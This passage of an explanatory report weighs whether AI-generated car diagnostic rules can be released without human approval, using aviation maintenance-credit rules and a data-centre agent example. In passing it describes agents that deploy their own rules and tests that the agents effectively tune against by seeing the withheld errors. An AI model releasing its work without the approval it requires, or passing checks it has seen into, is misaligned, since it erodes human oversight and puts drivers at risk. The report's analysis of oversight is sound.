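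For minimal risk, normal quality management is enough if a person checks that the output is plausible. Low risk requires continuous monitoring. Medium risk requires explicit validation before use and a person who confirms that the output is correct. For high risk, Otten and colleagues want comprehensive validation, a fallback if the model fails, and a structured safety argument like the one engineers write for a braking system. People must also be able to intervene at all times.

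Otten and colleagues say that the framework still needs validation. It also leaves out two things that matter for diagnostic rules. The risk class doesn't depend on how widely a company uses the output, so a rule for 400 cars gets the same rating as one for 400,000. A brake warning is also in the same class as a brake all-clear, although the two fail in very different ways.

### Approval in name only

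A person's signature alone doesn't make a use assistive. In one of the framework's examples, people with little legal knowledge describe a situation, and a language model decides whether a certain law applies. Otten and colleagues rate this as fully automated, even though a person is present, because the users can't tell whether the answer is right.

A reviewer of diagnostic rules can be in the same position. If reviewers see only the formula and the agent's reasons, and not the near-miss cars, they can't discover that the rule lacks an exception for the wheel-speed signal.

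Lack of time does more damage when the reviewer also lacks the power to refuse. The reviewer described earlier receives 40 candidates a week and can check eight carefully. If the software releases every candidate after five days unless someone objects, the other 32 go live unread. If 30 per cent of candidates are wrong, about ten wrong rules a week reach the fleet instead of one every two weeks, and each has a responsible reviewer on record.

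A very high approval rate can mean that reviewers are barely checking the rules, or that the agent writes good ones. The maker can test which is true by mixing rules with known errors into the review queue. If reviewers approve these almost as often as real candidates, their approval is weak evidence that a rule is sound, and the maker should treat the released rules as unsupervised.

A technician in the workshop can't make up for missing approval either, because the rule sends the technician only flagged cars.

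### Adding a warning or removing a safeguard

Suppose 300 cars have corroded connectors, and an inspection at the yearly service finds 80 per cent of them. Without a rule, 60 faulty cars go unnoticed. The maker can add a rule to the inspection, or replace the inspection with the rule. If the rule's misses are independent of the inspection's, these are the numbers of faulty cars that still go unnoticed:

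| Rule's true sensitivity | Rule added to the inspection | Rule replaces the inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 30 |
| 80% | 12 | 60 |
| 50% | 30 | 150 |
| 2% | 59 | 294 |

The last row is the earlier candidate with the needless condition about low brake fluid. As long as the inspections continue unchanged, adding a rule can't increase the number of faulty cars that go unnoticed, however bad the rule is. A rule that replaces the inspections misses fewer faulty cars than they do only if its sensitivity is above 80 per cent, and the maker has to know this before the inspections stop.

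An extra warning can do some harm, contrary to what was assumed above. Aerossurance's *Helicopter HUMS Maintenance Credit* notes that invasive inspection and disassembly carry an inherent risk of maintenance error. Suppose the added ABS rule sends 3,000 sound cars to workshops, and technicians damage the connector's seal in one car out of 200, creating 15 new faults. A rule with 90 per cent sensitivity would still be worthwhile, because it would find 54 faulty cars that the inspection misses, but a rule with 20 per cent sensitivity would find only 12, fewer than the number of new faults.

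Warnings can also change what people do. An owner who knows that the maker is watching the car may ignore the ABS lamp, and a workshop that gets many false alarms may rush the real repairs. If the response to a flag is to cut the car's drive power, a false alarm itself creates a danger.

Adding a warning is safer than removing a safeguard only if the maker limits false alarms and the other safeguards keep working in practice. Even so, the difference in risk is large enough to justify asking for much more evidence before removing a safeguard, because false alarms show up in repair records within weeks, while a missed brake fault may stay hidden until a crash.

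### How helicopters earn fewer inspections

Aviation regulators have long separated these two uses. Health and usage monitoring systems collect sensor data from helicopters, for example to detect wear from vibrations in the rotors and gearboxes. According to Aerossurance, the industry hoped from the early days to earn "maintenance credit", which means using the data to reduce physical inspections.

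*PHM Standards Panel 2012* (Walz, 2012), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) presentation, gives three basic requirements for credit: the applicant must qualify the equipment, validate the credit, and provide instructions for keeping the aircraft airworthy. These requirements cover everything from the sensor to the final result, including ground equipment, so analysis run on a server isn't exempt. *HUMS* (Lougee, 2002) lists similar elements in MG 15, the FAA's guidance on these systems, along with actions that can make the system less critical.

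The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) no longer recognises MG 15 for vibration monitoring and has written its own guidance. EASA's *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024) calls for "direct evidence" before a system can receive credit. This evidence can come from service experience with the same or a similar helicopter, or from tests in which a fault develops naturally or engineers plant a defect. Computer models and good results in other applications count only as indirect evidence.

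As a starting point, EASA suggests two to seven tests for each aspect of performance, with seven for complex systems that guard against catastrophic failures. Even after seven successes, the true miss rate could still be about 35 per cent. But EASA also wants proof that the damage grows slowly enough to allow at least three reviews of the data between when it becomes detectable and when the part fails. If that interval is 30 flight hours, someone has to review the data at least every ten.

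Carmakers shouldn't copy these numbers. Repeated reviews help if misses are random, but a Boolean rule can miss the same car every time. Without its exception for the wheel-speed signal, the ABS rule would miss the same sixty cars at every check.

The next step, "controlled service introduction", would transfer better. The manufacturer collects data from helicopters in use to confirm the assumptions behind its tests. Credit normally takes effect before this phase ends, so the earlier evidence has to justify it. If that evidence leaves important questions open, EASA can grant partial credit or none, and full credit then typically needs a separate approval. For example, a manufacturer that wants to extend an inspection interval from 10 flight hours to 100 might have to accept a smaller extension first.

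For US airlines and other operators, FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022) adds controls on daily use. The document is voluntary guidance, but it describes how to get the authorisation that an operator needs for maintenance credit. The operator gives the FAA at least 90 days' notice, and a person with the appropriate certificate is responsible for any decision, based on the data, that an aircraft system is safe. Monitoring can never replace a "Required Inspection Item", a check that regulations single out. If data are missing, a technician may have to do the traditional check. A carmaker could adopt the same principle by never treating a car as cleared when it has stopped sending data.

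Tasks that don't affect airworthiness don't need FAA authorisation. EASA also lets manufacturers install purely advisory systems without the evidence it requires for credit, but the documentation must state that the system has no safety benefit and can't replace any maintenance that safety depends on. In comments published by EASA, one respondent objected that this statement "promotes a falsity", because extra data can prompt a repair before a catastrophic failure. The respondent is probably right about the benefit, but the statement discourages mechanics from assuming that nothing is wrong when there is no alert.

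This caution has a drawback, since the vast majority of aircraft inspections find no defect, according to *Regulatory Pathways to Certifiable CBM Solutions in Aviation* (2025). Yet the helicopter association HAI (2010) reported that no application for maintenance credit had yet succeeded. According to a 2023 airline industry paper cited in *Regulatory Aspects for Health Management in Aviation*, regulators, operators and manufacturers still did not recognise certified credit.

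Walz suggests introducing a system more gradually, first in a supporting role and then, once it has matured, in a critical one. A carmaker could do this by running the ABS rule for a year while the yearly inspections continue. Technicians would open connectors in both flagged and unflagged cars, so they would find some of the faults that the rule missed. The carmaker would no longer get this evidence after the inspections stopped.

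### The case for automatic release

Math and colleagues call CAREP a step toward "fully automated fault diagnostics". Experts also make mistakes when they write and approve rules, so it is only fair to compare an automatic system with real, busy reviewers.

Delaying a good rule can also hurt people. Suppose 300 cars have a brake fault, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of crashing because of it in any week. If approval takes ten weeks, about three crashes happen in the meantime. A rule that found 90 per cent of the cars on the first day could have prevented most of those crashes.

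The strongest argument for releasing some rules automatically is that reviewing everything can weaken the reviews that matter most. If 32 of the 40 weekly candidates concern minor faults, releasing those without review would give the reviewer three hours for each of the eight serious ones instead of 36 minutes. A wrong message about a seat heater sends some owners to the workshop needlessly, but the maker can withdraw the rule from its server within minutes.

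Data centres seem to offer a precedent. *SIGMA* (2025), from a team at Microsoft Research, describes a cluster of about 2,000 chips for training AI models, where new kinds of hardware fault keep appearing. One language-model agent writes a detection rule as a short program, and another runs it and repairs coding errors. A third tests the rule on withheld data and, if it is less accurate than the previous version, sends it back with the misclassified examples. In one case, the agents took three rounds and less than an hour to produce a rule that distinguished a user's programming mistake from a hardware fault that could produce the same error message.

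The main text describes agents that deploy such rules themselves and mentions no human approval. But according to an appendix, the AI system was not yet running online, and engineers used it offline to reduce their workload. The paper doesn't explain who approved its rules before they went into use. In July 2025, the cluster recovered from 98 per cent of hardware failures without human help. This shows that automatic detection and recovery can work, but it doesn't show that generated rules are safe to use without approval.

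The agents' test is also weaker than it sounds, because they see which withheld examples a rule got wrong and then try again.

Even if the agents did release rules without human approval, mistakes would be much less serious in a data centre than in a car. A false alarm takes a sound machine out of service for a few hours, and the job continues on another. A missed fault often stops the whole training job, so people soon notice. The system can also check a diagnosis by isolating the suspect machine and seeing whether the job recovers. A car with a corroded connector, by contrast, may drive normally for months, so a missed fault can go unnoticed.

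### The case for approving every rule

A wrong rule repeats its mistake across the whole fleet. Monitoring would reveal many of the false alarms but few of the missed faults. In the battery recalls, missed faults were discovered only after more cars had burned. Testing before release can't reveal these misses either when the faults are rare and severe, because there are too few confirmed cases to test against.

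An expert can check the flagged cars and phone the owners in danger before the review is finished. That would prevent many of the crashes in the example without letting the agent contact anyone, which weakens the argument about delay.

Deciding which rules are minor is harder, because a correct rule about a minor problem can hide a brake fault. Suppose an agent releases a rule for weak batteries that tells technicians to fit a new battery and clear the fault memory. Some of the flagged cars also have a corroded ABS connector. When technicians clear the memory, they also erase the lost-communication code caused by the connector, so for a while the ABS rule has nothing to detect.

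A person, not the agent, therefore has to consider both how serious the fault is and what the response to a rule could conceal. This sorting takes some of the time that automatic release would save, but a person can do it once for a whole group, such as all seat-heating faults. Saving reviewers' time therefore justifies lighter treatment for minor rules, but not releasing rules for severe faults without approval, because the time saved is meant for reviewing those.

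### Where to draw the line

These conditions are inferences from the aviation precedents and from the ways a rule can fail. Unsupervised deployment is unacceptable if any of them is true:

- The rule clears a car, or it replaces, delays or cancels an inspection, repair or existing warning.
- The fault could injure someone, or the response to the rule could hide another fault that might.
- The rule can restrict how the car drives.
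- The maker has no way to learn of missed faults except from the rule itself.
- The maker can't quickly stop the rule and trace every car it checked.

A rule also counts as unsupervised if its reviewer lacked the time, evidence or authority to reject it.

A maker could justify releasing a rule without individual approval if all of these are true:

- A person has classed both the fault and the response to it as minor.
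- The rule only adds advice, and every existing check continues.
- The rule has passed the logical checks and a silent trial, with a false-alarm limit that engineers set beforehand.
- The release software caps the number of owners the rule can contact each week and stops the rule if technicians find too many sound cars.
- People have reviewed at least 300 earlier candidates of the same kind, from the same version of the agent, without finding a serious error.
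- People keep reviewing a random sample of the released rules, and a single serious error brings back full approval.

Even after 300 clean reviews, up to 1 per cent of candidates could contain a serious error, or slightly more if the reviewers missed some. At 32 minor candidates a week, 300 reviews would take more than nine weeks, and the count should restart whenever the model or prompt changes.

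A rule that replaces an inspection should always need approval. The maker should first run it alongside the inspection, then lengthen the interval between inspections in steps. If technicians find faults the rule missed, the maker should return to the shorter interval.
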